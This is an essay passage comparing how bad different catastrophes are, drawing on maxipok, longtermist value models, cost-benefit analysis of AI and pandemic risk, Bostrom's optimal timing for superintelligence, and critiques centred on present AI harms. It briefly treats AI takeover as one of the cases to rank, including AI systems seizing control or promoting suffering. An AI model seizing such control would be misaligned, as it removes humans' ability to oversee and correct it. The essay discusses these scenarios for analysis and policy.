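Even if valorium is possible, groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. If groups that make valorium held 30% of the stars, the future would reach about 30% of its possible value. Slightly raising their share before settlement began would improve everything that followed without averting any catastrophe. This reply works best if a few groups hold most of the resources. If thousands of societies each held a small part, their differences would largely average out and the total would be hard to change, so the priority would again be to survive until settlement.

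Uncertainty also counts against the all-or-nothing assumption. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that futures are all or nothing and that they are spread evenly from worthless to best. They should then put about a 40% chance on a future worth between 10% and 90% of the maximum. A defender could answer that if the assumption is true, the best futures are so much better that this possibility should dominate the average. But the same reasoning favours even more extreme theories, on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the rest. Nobody can reject these theories with enough confidence to offset the stakes, so the average would grow without limit.

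Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, since dictatorships fall and values drift. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if this were true, the right goal would be the survival of any civilisation that descends from ours, which is narrower than maxipok. Keeping AI under human control would no longer be a priority, because AI systems that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation themselves. They also reject the premise and think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, mainly because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and the first settlers of a star system might be able to hold it forever.

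MacAskill and Assadi therefore want longtermists to work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include decisions about the rights of digital minds, who may claim resources in space, and how many countries or companies control the most advanced AI. Some of their proposals are fairly modest, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth.

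### Surviving and flourishing

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), which introduces the essay series *Better Futures*, uses a simpler model. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives, multiplied by the share of the best feasible value that humanity achieves if it survives. "Surviving" here means avoiding any near-term event that leaves the future with almost no value, so a takeover by AI systems that create nothing worthwhile counts as a failure to survive, even if humans live on.

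Suppose the chance of surviving is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points, while guaranteeing survivors the best feasible future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. MacAskill therefore calls failing to flourish a problem 36 times as large as failing to survive. In this model, failing to flourish is the larger problem whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the share of the best feasible value that survivors achieve. Ord estimates existential risk at about one in six. At that level of risk, failing to survive would be the larger problem only if survivors achieved more than five-sixths of the best feasible value.

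A society can be wonderful by our standards and still achieve only a small share of its potential. MacAskill compares us to medieval peasants who dreamed of Cockaigne, a land of endless food and youth. They might have thought today's rich countries were Cockaigne, yet these countries are far from perfect.

MacAskill admits that if his argument fails, it is probably because nobody knows how to improve the distant future. But he thinks work on improving it is neglected, because people care much more about staying alive than about whether their remote descendants make a subtle moral mistake. By his figures, Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. He infers that existential risk can be high only if there is a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that such failures are normal for problems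 that require foresight, since people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing.

A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, pointed out that wide support for preventing extinction has two opposite effects. Having more allies makes preventing extinction easier, but it also leaves work on values more neglected. MacAskill agreed. Which effect is larger remains an open question.

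### In defence of a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his EA Forum posts, Cotton-Barratt defends maxipok as a heuristic. Any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, so he would judge maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim, which Bostrom may never have believed. He also argues that showing better actions exist isn't enough if nobody can identify them. He likes the pair's practical advice but thinks they haven't shown that following these suggestions would do more good than following maxipok.

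His most important objection is about lock-in. He suspects that most lock-ins that predictably move the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. These would already count as existential catastrophes, so someone who follows maxipok would try to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

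That exception is close to MacAskill and Assadi's own argument about divided resources. They also acknowledge replacing Bostrom's rule with a more precise one, and say that, in their experience, people commonly hold views of this kind. In comments on a paper by Ord, MacAskill gives a more general reason to look beyond drastic losses. He argues that humanity will plausibly either die out within a thousand years or last for billions, so it makes sense to treat its duration as all or nothing, but the average value of the future could fall anywhere between the best and the worst possible.

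Much of this dispute depends on how much of the future's value a typical bad lock-in would destroy. If it would destroy 95%, the two sides will mostly recommend the same work, but if it would destroy 5% or 20%, someone who follows maxipok will overlook it. Nobody has good evidence on this, and both sides rely on judgement. Maxipok has a political advantage, since rival governments can more easily agree not to end the world than on what a good future would be like.

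### Comparing lasting changes

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares lasting changes by their significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world, on average, while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on the action, since it might have come about anyway. Multiplying the three gives the long-term value of bringing it about. Suppose a treaty improves the world by 2 units a year for 10,000 years, but a similar treaty would otherwise have been in force for 9,900 of those years. Its contingency is 1%, so its value is 2 × 10,000 × 0.01, or 200 units. Ignoring contingency would give 20,000.

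Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, develops a more detailed method. He plots the value of humanity at each moment, v(t), against time. If humanity lasts until time τ, the value of its future is the area under the curve,

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄τ,

where v̄ is the average value per year. An action changes the curve, and its long-term value is the area it adds or removes. The method requires that people can date each piece of value and add the pieces up, so it doesn't fit a theory on which what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. It also leaves out parts of morality that are not about value, such as unbreakable rules.

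Ord calculates the value of four idealised changes and compares them with reducing near-term existential risk. In the table, v₀ is the value per year now and v_τ is the value per year at the end of humanity's future.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens δt years earlier | About (v_τ − v₀)δt if the end date is fixed; about −v₀δt if the end also comes earlier |
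| Speed-up | Events happen γ_t times as fast from now on | About (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ_t)τ if the end date is fixed; −v̄(1 − 1/γ_t)τ if the end also comes earlier |
| Gain | Every year improves by a fixed amount, δv | τδv |
| Enhancement | Every year becomes γ_v times as valuable | (γ_v − 1)v̄τ |
| Lower existential risk | The chance of surviving becomes γ_p times as high | (γ_p − 1)v̄τ |

An advancement affects every later year, but its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. If the end date is fixed, moving everything forward by a year in effect replaces one year at today's level with one at the final level. If progress also brings the end closer, humanity loses a year like the present one. For a million-year future spent mostly at a high plateau, Ord finds that an advancement of one year does about as much good as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks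 raising the chance of survival by that amount is much more achievable.

Enhancements are a stronger rival to risk reduction because both multiply the value of the whole future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the future's expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125, which does exactly as much good as an enhancement of 1.25%. In the world-government case, better odds of survival multiply the expected value by 1/0.99, and authoritarian control multiplies it by 0.95. The combined factor is about 0.96, a loss of about 4%, as before.

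Ord doubts that many enhancements are contingent. If one scientist misses a discovery, another usually makes it later, whereas existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition. MacAskill answers that an improvement may never happen if future people don't want it. For example, if pleasure is what matters but the people in charge care only about satisfying preferences, they may never want to change. MacAskill thinks Ord's doubt is justified only if future people will discover the moral truth and act on it.

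### Futures worse than extinction

If extinction counts as zero, a future with more suffering than happiness has negative value, and each further year of it makes the total worse. So a dictatorship whose subjects live in lasting misery could be worse than extinction, and so could some AI takeovers. MacAskill notes that an AI that promotes suffering, or something that involves a lot of it, is much worse than one that promotes something valueless. People can therefore still make the future better or worse even if they fail to align AI with human values.

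The two-part formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, so it leaves out the benefit of making one less bad. Suppose survival without catastrophe is worth 1, and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe with so much suffering that it is worth −10. Halving the suffering, and so raising that value to −5, would add 0.05 to the expected value of the future, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. Removing a 1% risk of painless extinction, which is worth 0, would add only 0.01.

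To argue that badness has no floor, MacAskill and Assadi imagine in the Forethought paper that all the solar system's resources support a vast population in excruciating pain. Suppose a technology would painlessly end civilisation with probability p, but would otherwise make the population ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is right when 10(1 − p) is less than 1, so when p is above 0.9. (The paper gives the condition as p below 0.1, which seems to swap the two probabilities.) MacAskill and Assadi think it at least fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the number of victims.

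Suffering poses a problem for the idea that value has a ceiling. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If a happy civilisation in one of them is near the ceiling, and there is no limit to how bad suffering can make a future, the worst possible future would be more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. Even a one in 10^22 chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt the ceiling, and do not recommend extinction. The calculation also lets a tiny probability of an enormous loss determine the conclusion, which many people would reject.

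A commenter on MacAskill's essay about flourishing argued that promoting flourishing is more reliably good than promoting survival, because survival is only good if the future is. MacAskill agreed, and added that worlds where people have greatly reduced existential risk are more likely to be ones where the risk was high and much else was going badly. Another commenter, Ben West, replied that it is hard to find measures that reliably make the future flourish. Giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from harm, for example, but humans could lose power almost at once because digital minds would greatly outnumber them.

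### Where the seven cases fall

If each event were certain, G would still rank near the top, though not necessarily first, because almost the whole future would be lost. E, the permanent dictatorship, could rank almost anywhere. A fairly benign regime that reduced the future's value by 5% would be a twentieth as bad as extinction, one that wasted nearly all of that value would be about as bad as extinction, and one that kept vast numbers of people in misery would be worse. F's rank varies in the same way with the AI systems' goals. If they left part of the universe to humans, the loss would also depend on the size of that part.

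How much D and C harm the long-run future depends on how the survivors live as well as on whether they rebuild. Suppose the survivors of D fully restored the population and technology, but their institutions made every later year 5% worse. The loss to the future would equal the expected loss from a 5% chance of never recovering. C could also cause a lasting loss if governments permanently kept the emergency powers they took during the pandemic.

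A can rise the most from its rank under maxipok. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud and discriminatory decisions have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to institutions that make the future permanently 5% worse. The expected loss is five millionths of the future. If C has a one-in-a-million chance of causing permanent collapse, as in the earlier example, and no other lasting effects, its expected loss is about one millionth, so A would rank above C. But nobody has measured A's chance of doing this, and its expected loss shrinks if later generations would correct the injustice or if the same institutions would have arisen anyway. It is harder to see how a year's deaths from malaria would permanently change values or institutions, so B usually comes last.

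## The view that harm to people alive now should set the ranking

Many people will feel that a ranking is wrong if it puts a year's deaths from malaria last. One way to avoid that result is to count only each harm's effects on people already alive, by adding up expected deaths, expected years of life lost, or a monetary value that represents both.

Different measures of harm can produce different rankings. Counting deaths gives a child and a ninety-year-old equal weight, while counting life-years gives more weight to malaria, which mostly kills young children. Measuring harm in money also captures losses that kill nobody, such as savings lost to fraud, but it requires putting a price on a life.

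### Reasons to stop at the present generation

Some people reach this position through the person-affecting view, which differs slightly because it also counts people who will exist whatever anyone does, such as a child who will be born in 2050 regardless. Few people in the distant future belong to that group, because a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and within a few generations this changes who nearly everyone is. Somebody who owes her existence to a wasteful energy policy cannot complain that it made her worse off, as long as her life is worth living. Parfit called this the non-identity problem and took it as a reason to look for a different theory.

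Other people care about future generations but don't want governments to spend taxes on a moral premise that most taxpayers reject. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, although both are sympathetic to longtermism. They object that the usual longtermist argument, which treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, would justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule reduction in existential risk. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or maintain permanently isolated colonies of people trained to rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and spend less on pensions, medical care, parks and sport, and voters would soon remove it.

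Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes than the United States now does, even if future generations do not matter. They also claim that a policy based on this analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. That depends on the cheapest measures providing most of the reduction. The two policies clearly differ on refuges designed to help civilisation recover after a disaster like case D, since these do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would have governments build them only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future.

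### The price of a small risk

Suppose a safety measure cuts each of 10,000 people's chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, and each of them would pay $700 for it. Together they would pay $7 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth.

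Analysts estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The same method works for catastrophes. Take one that would kill everyone in a country of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves, in expectation,

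0.001 × 330,000,000 = 330,000 lives.

At $7 million each, this is worth $2.31 trillion, or $7,000 per citizen. The calculation needs no opinion about the next million years.

### What discounting does

Analysts also discount, counting a cost or benefit for less the later it comes. At a yearly rate r, a loss L that occurs in t years counts as L/(1 + r)^t today. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies use rates between 2% and 7%. Here is how those rates change the present count of 8 billion deaths if an analyst discounts the deaths themselves.

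| Yearly rate | If the deaths come in 10 years | If they come in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 2% | 6.6 billion | 152 million |
| 3% | 6.0 billion | 22 million |
| 7% | 4.1 billion | 10,600 |

At a 3% annual discount rate, a loss 200 years away counts for about 1/369 as much as the same loss today, so human extinction in 2226 would rank below case C today. At 7%, it would rank below the harm malaria does in one year.

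There are two good reasons to discount future money, but neither applies to wellbeing. First, a dollar that earns 3% a year above inflation grows to $369 in 200 years, so anyone who must pay $369 then can set aside $1 now. Second, later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less. Nobody can invest a year of good health and get back 369 years of it later, and a broken leg will hurt as much in 2226 as it does today. If the same rate applied to lives, an official would have been justified in preventing one death in 1826 at the expense of 369 deaths in 2026.

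Defenders of discounting reply that people care less about later benefits, and that an accountable government should respect this. The reply works when citizens postpone a benefit to themselves, but is much weaker when the loss falls on people who are not yet born and have no vote. Humanity might also die out before 2226 for some other reason, but an analyst can include the probability of that without treating any life as worth less.

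People who count only the present generation can mostly avoid the dispute over how much to discount future harms, because nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. Even a discount rate of 7% a year only halves a loss over ten years.

### A budget for catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures that the US government could fund over ten years. The package includes vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion, and assume it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe unusually strictly, as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

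Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people this saves 181,500 lives. The total is lower than the 330,000 in the earlier example because some people would survive. At the low price of $7 million a life the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end, and they discount at 7%:

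$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider the inputs to this estimate cautious. If the package cut risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life saved were valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate were 3%, the benefit would exceed $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

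The estimate of 0.1 percentage points matters most and has the least evidence behind it. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package would still break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. The result also depends on the dollar value given to a year of life in good health, for which American health economists often use a threshold of $50,000. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is about $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, it is only half the cost. Shulman and Thornley answer that the $50,000 figure is arbitrary and out of date, and that many of the individual measures would pass a cost-benefit test even at that value.

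Of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs in this budget, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. The calculation therefore doesn't show that very large spending on AI safety would pay for itself, only that $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.0015 percentage points.

The case for preventing pandemics can rest on the damage from COVID-19, without an estimate for an unprecedented event. One study put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If similar pandemics occur about once a century, cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost.

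A national calculation like this leaves out foreigners, including most of the people malaria kills. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including them, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide. If everyone now alive counts equally, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million expected lives, at $80,000 each. A malaria programme that saves lives for less than that does more good per dollar, as long as there are still people for it to protect. On the more generous estimate of 0.5 points, the threshold falls to $16,000.

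### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

A full accounting also has to include AI's possible benefits to people now alive. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person consumes 1 unit a year today, and each year of life is worth 5 units of wellbeing. In one case, wellbeing is 5 + ln(c), where c is consumption, so it rises more and more slowly but without limit. In the other, it is 6 − 1/c, which stays below 6. The table gives the largest one-time risk of death the person should accept for a better life.

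| Wellbeing per year | Ten times the consumption | A thousand times | Ten times, and twice as many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + ln(c) | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| 6 − 1/c | 15% | 17% | 58% |

Someone in the second row has little use for more wealth once they are comfortable, and no amount of it would justify a risk above 17%. But each extra year of life is worth about as much to them as the last, which is why Jones found, to his surprise, that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced mortality. Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* in 2024 and found that the case for high risks weakens if the economy would also grow without AI, because the alternative is then a future already better than the present.

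In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes it as given that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The paper begins with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output trying to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous, a comparable effort might be worthwhile.

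His model has one representative person who divides income between consumption and safety. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If a life is worth $10 million, V is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the person should spend nearly 1.8% of income on safety.

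Jones's full calculation assumes that people care only about themselves and face a one-time risk of 1% that arrives after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's entire output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3%. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

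Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, varying the initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, which happens when the risk is so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar buys too little safety. With his other assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero at an initial risk of 0.1%.

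These sums are far larger than the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, which is about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of American output. Spending 8.1% would come to about $2.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley priced a list of existing proposals, whereas Jones assumed a curve relating spending to safety and found the best point on it. Nobody has measured that curve, and it is especially uncertain at trillions of dollars, when there may be too few researchers to hire. His model is therefore stronger evidence that a selfish public should want higher spending than it is for any particular share.

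### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a long delay could deprive people now alive of their only chance of a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long they should be willing to wait for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and his answer alarmed some readers who worry about AI. He compares building such AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so the paper does not withdraw his earlier argument about astronomical waste.

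His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

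The model counts only life-years, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Few people would think the second outcome fair. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's support for rapid AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom offers the 97% only as the point where life expectancy stops rising, and he then adds discounting, diminishing returns to extra years, and priority for people who are badly off.

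The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. If superintelligence is ready now, the risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the added safety work saves more people than the number who would die that year but would have survived a launch. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is a little over nine years.

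Medical progress enters the formula through m₀. The slower it is without superintelligence, the more people die while waiting, and the stronger the reason to launch early. Bostrom doubts that weaker AI systems will reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But waiting would do much less harm if doctors learned to slow ageing by other means. He imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now. In the example with a 20% risk, cutting m₀ to a tenth lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 24 years. The effect is smaller in his fuller models, where most of the safety gains come soon after the system is ready and people discount later years at 3%.

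The death rate Bostrom uses probably makes waiting look more harmful than it is. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of the population, but his model assumes 2.5%. He chose a constant rate that gives the right average lifespan, but real deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people die during a short delay than the model implies. Putting 0.8% into his formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the true answer lies between those two figures.

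Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, since a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. His advice is compatible with Jones's, because spending on safety lowers the risk without causing delay. Anyone who wants an early launch therefore has even more reason to pay for it.

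### Official definitions of a catastrophe

Governments usually compare disasters using a coarser measure than expected value. The British government updated its National Risk Register on 14 July 2026 (BCI, *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, 2026). The register scores sudden emergencies from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and places them on a grid (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026).

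| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within the next two for malicious acts such as cyber-attacks. Impact covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

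A pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. So does a failure of water infrastructure that cuts off drinking water. The scale gets coarser towards the top. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" covers up to 200 deaths, so only two scores are left for everything larger. If Britain suffered its proportionate share of the deaths, case C would kill about 860,000 people there and case G nearly 70 million, but both would score 5.

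The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom, where chances of one in 600 and one in a billion both score 1, so readers can't calculate expected deaths from the two scores. The register probably leaves out extinction anyway, because it covers the worst plausible version of each risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that needs a separate method, although it also considers how AI could make sudden emergencies worse.

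AI-specific rules define catastrophe by a minimum amount of harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the minimum at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, and the state later amended the act. Companies have used higher figures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

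A minimum is enough to decide when a legal duty or a company's precautions should apply, but it cannot rank the harms above it. Case C kills 2 million times as many people as SB 53's minimum and case G 160 million times as many, yet both count as catastrophic. Adding a level for every tenfold increase in deaths would separate C from G, but D and G would still share a level because their death tolls differ by only about 1%. A scale that separates D from G would have to record whether humanity recovers.

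### Where the seven cases fall

If each event were certain, the order by number of deaths would be G, D, C and B. On this view, the difference between D and G, which Parfit thought the greatest of all, almost disappears. The two versions of G tie, because an asteroid and an AI would kill the same people, and what happens afterwards doesn't count.

Probability can easily change this order. G kills 80 times as many people as C, so C has more expected deaths whenever it is more than 80 times as likely. B kills half a million people every year, which equals the expected deaths from a one-in-16,000 yearly chance of extinction. Measured by expected deaths, large catastrophes may still be the greater danger. Shulman and Thornley, relying mostly on Ord's estimates, put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at about 1.85% per decade. That comes to roughly 9 million expected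 deaths a year, about eighteen times the toll of malaria.

How fraud ranks against malaria depends on the dollar value the analyst gives each life. Suppose fraud costs 10 million people $2,000 each, or $20 billion in total, and malaria kills 500,000 people a year. At $7 million a life, a year of malaria is 175 times as bad as the fraud. But the value of a statistical life reflects what people can afford to pay, and most victims of malaria are poor. At $100,000 a life, the malaria deaths would come to $50 billion, only two and a half times the loss from fraud. Someone who thinks a poor person's life matters as much as a rich person's will want to use the same value for everyone, or count deaths instead.

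E and F might kill few people, so they could rank last by deaths but much higher by lost wellbeing. If a world dictatorship made life 10% worse for 8 billion people over 40 years, they would lose the equivalent of 32 billion years of life. C would take about 4 billion years of life if its victims would otherwise have lived another 40 years each. F could even benefit people now alive if the AI systems in control cured ageing and treated them well. Permanence adds little to the harm in either case, because a regime that lasts a million years does almost the same harm to people alive today as one that lasts a century, unless medicine greatly extends their lives.

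## The view that harms already happening have priority

A small chance of a disaster that kills billions can mean more expected deaths a year than malaria causes, so counting only the people alive now does not by itself put present harms first. Some researchers instead give priority to harms that are happening now, are caused by identifiable companies or agencies, and fall mostly on people with little power. Many of them study bias or working conditions in the AI industry, so they usually have case A in mind rather than malaria.

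People who give priority to harms already happening argue from evidence, justice and politics. These arguments often appear together in a single paragraph, but someone can accept one and reject the others.

### What people can document and test

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots". Three days later that paper's authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They objected that the letter did not address harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and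 a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, added wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care to the list of current harms. They asked policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research. They complained that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4, because the company would not describe the data it had trained the model on.

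Nobody has to estimate the probability of a harm that is already happening, and people can often find out whether a remedy works. A regulator can make an employer change its hiring software, then compare how many qualified applicants the employer rejects before and after. No such comparison is possible for a measure meant to prevent extinction. If humanity survives, nobody will know whether the measure helped, so a useless one could receive money for decades.

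This is a good reason to spend part of a budget where results are visible, but it does not show that the other dangers are smaller. Humans cannot study a precedent for their own extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with discussion of "actual risks", but a risk is actual before any harm occurs. Uncertainty alone does not justify a low estimate either. If a programme is equally likely to cut the chance of a disaster by one in 1,000 or by one in 100,000, the average cut is about one in 2,000, which is roughly half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one.

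Hanna and Bender also relied on a low opinion of the technology. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and they denied that the models could reason. This denial has become harder to defend as the models have improved, but the harms they listed do not depend on it, since a biased system can ruin a housing application whether or not it reasons.

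In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) for safety. They conclude that building AGI should not be an unquestioned goal. People who fear extinction could agree, since much of their concern is about a powerful system that nobody can test.

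### Strong claims and many weak ones

Part of the argument from justice is that the companies causing these harms profit from AI, while the people misidentified or underpaid because of it are mostly others. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another author of "Stochastic Parrots", called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have."

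Another part concerns adding up benefits. The philosopher Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a donor called Arthur who can afford one of two projects. He can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research that halves a country's risk of a catastrophe fatal to all its 100 million people, from one in a million to one in two million. The research saves more lives in expectation:

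100,000,000 × (1/1,000,000 − 1/2,000,000) = 50.

But the treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, about two million times the increase the research gives each of the 100 million people.

Curran doubts that Arthur should simply add up harms. She describes a man lying unconscious on a railway track and a bystander who can stop the train, which would make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the train kill him however many passengers there are, even if their small delays add up to more harm than one death. Nobody suffers the sum of the delays, and weighing them against his life seems disrespectful to him. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is right if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it, and they compare people's complaints one at a time. Other philosophers allow adding when the complaints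 are of similar strength, so that ten people facing quadriplegia can together outweigh one facing death.

Curran adapts an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to decide whether a small risk of death is similar enough to a large one to be weighed against it. In the example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and if he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. Curran argues that if Harry may not let the child die to avoid so small a risk, then people who each face a risk that small cannot combine their complaints to outweigh the child's.

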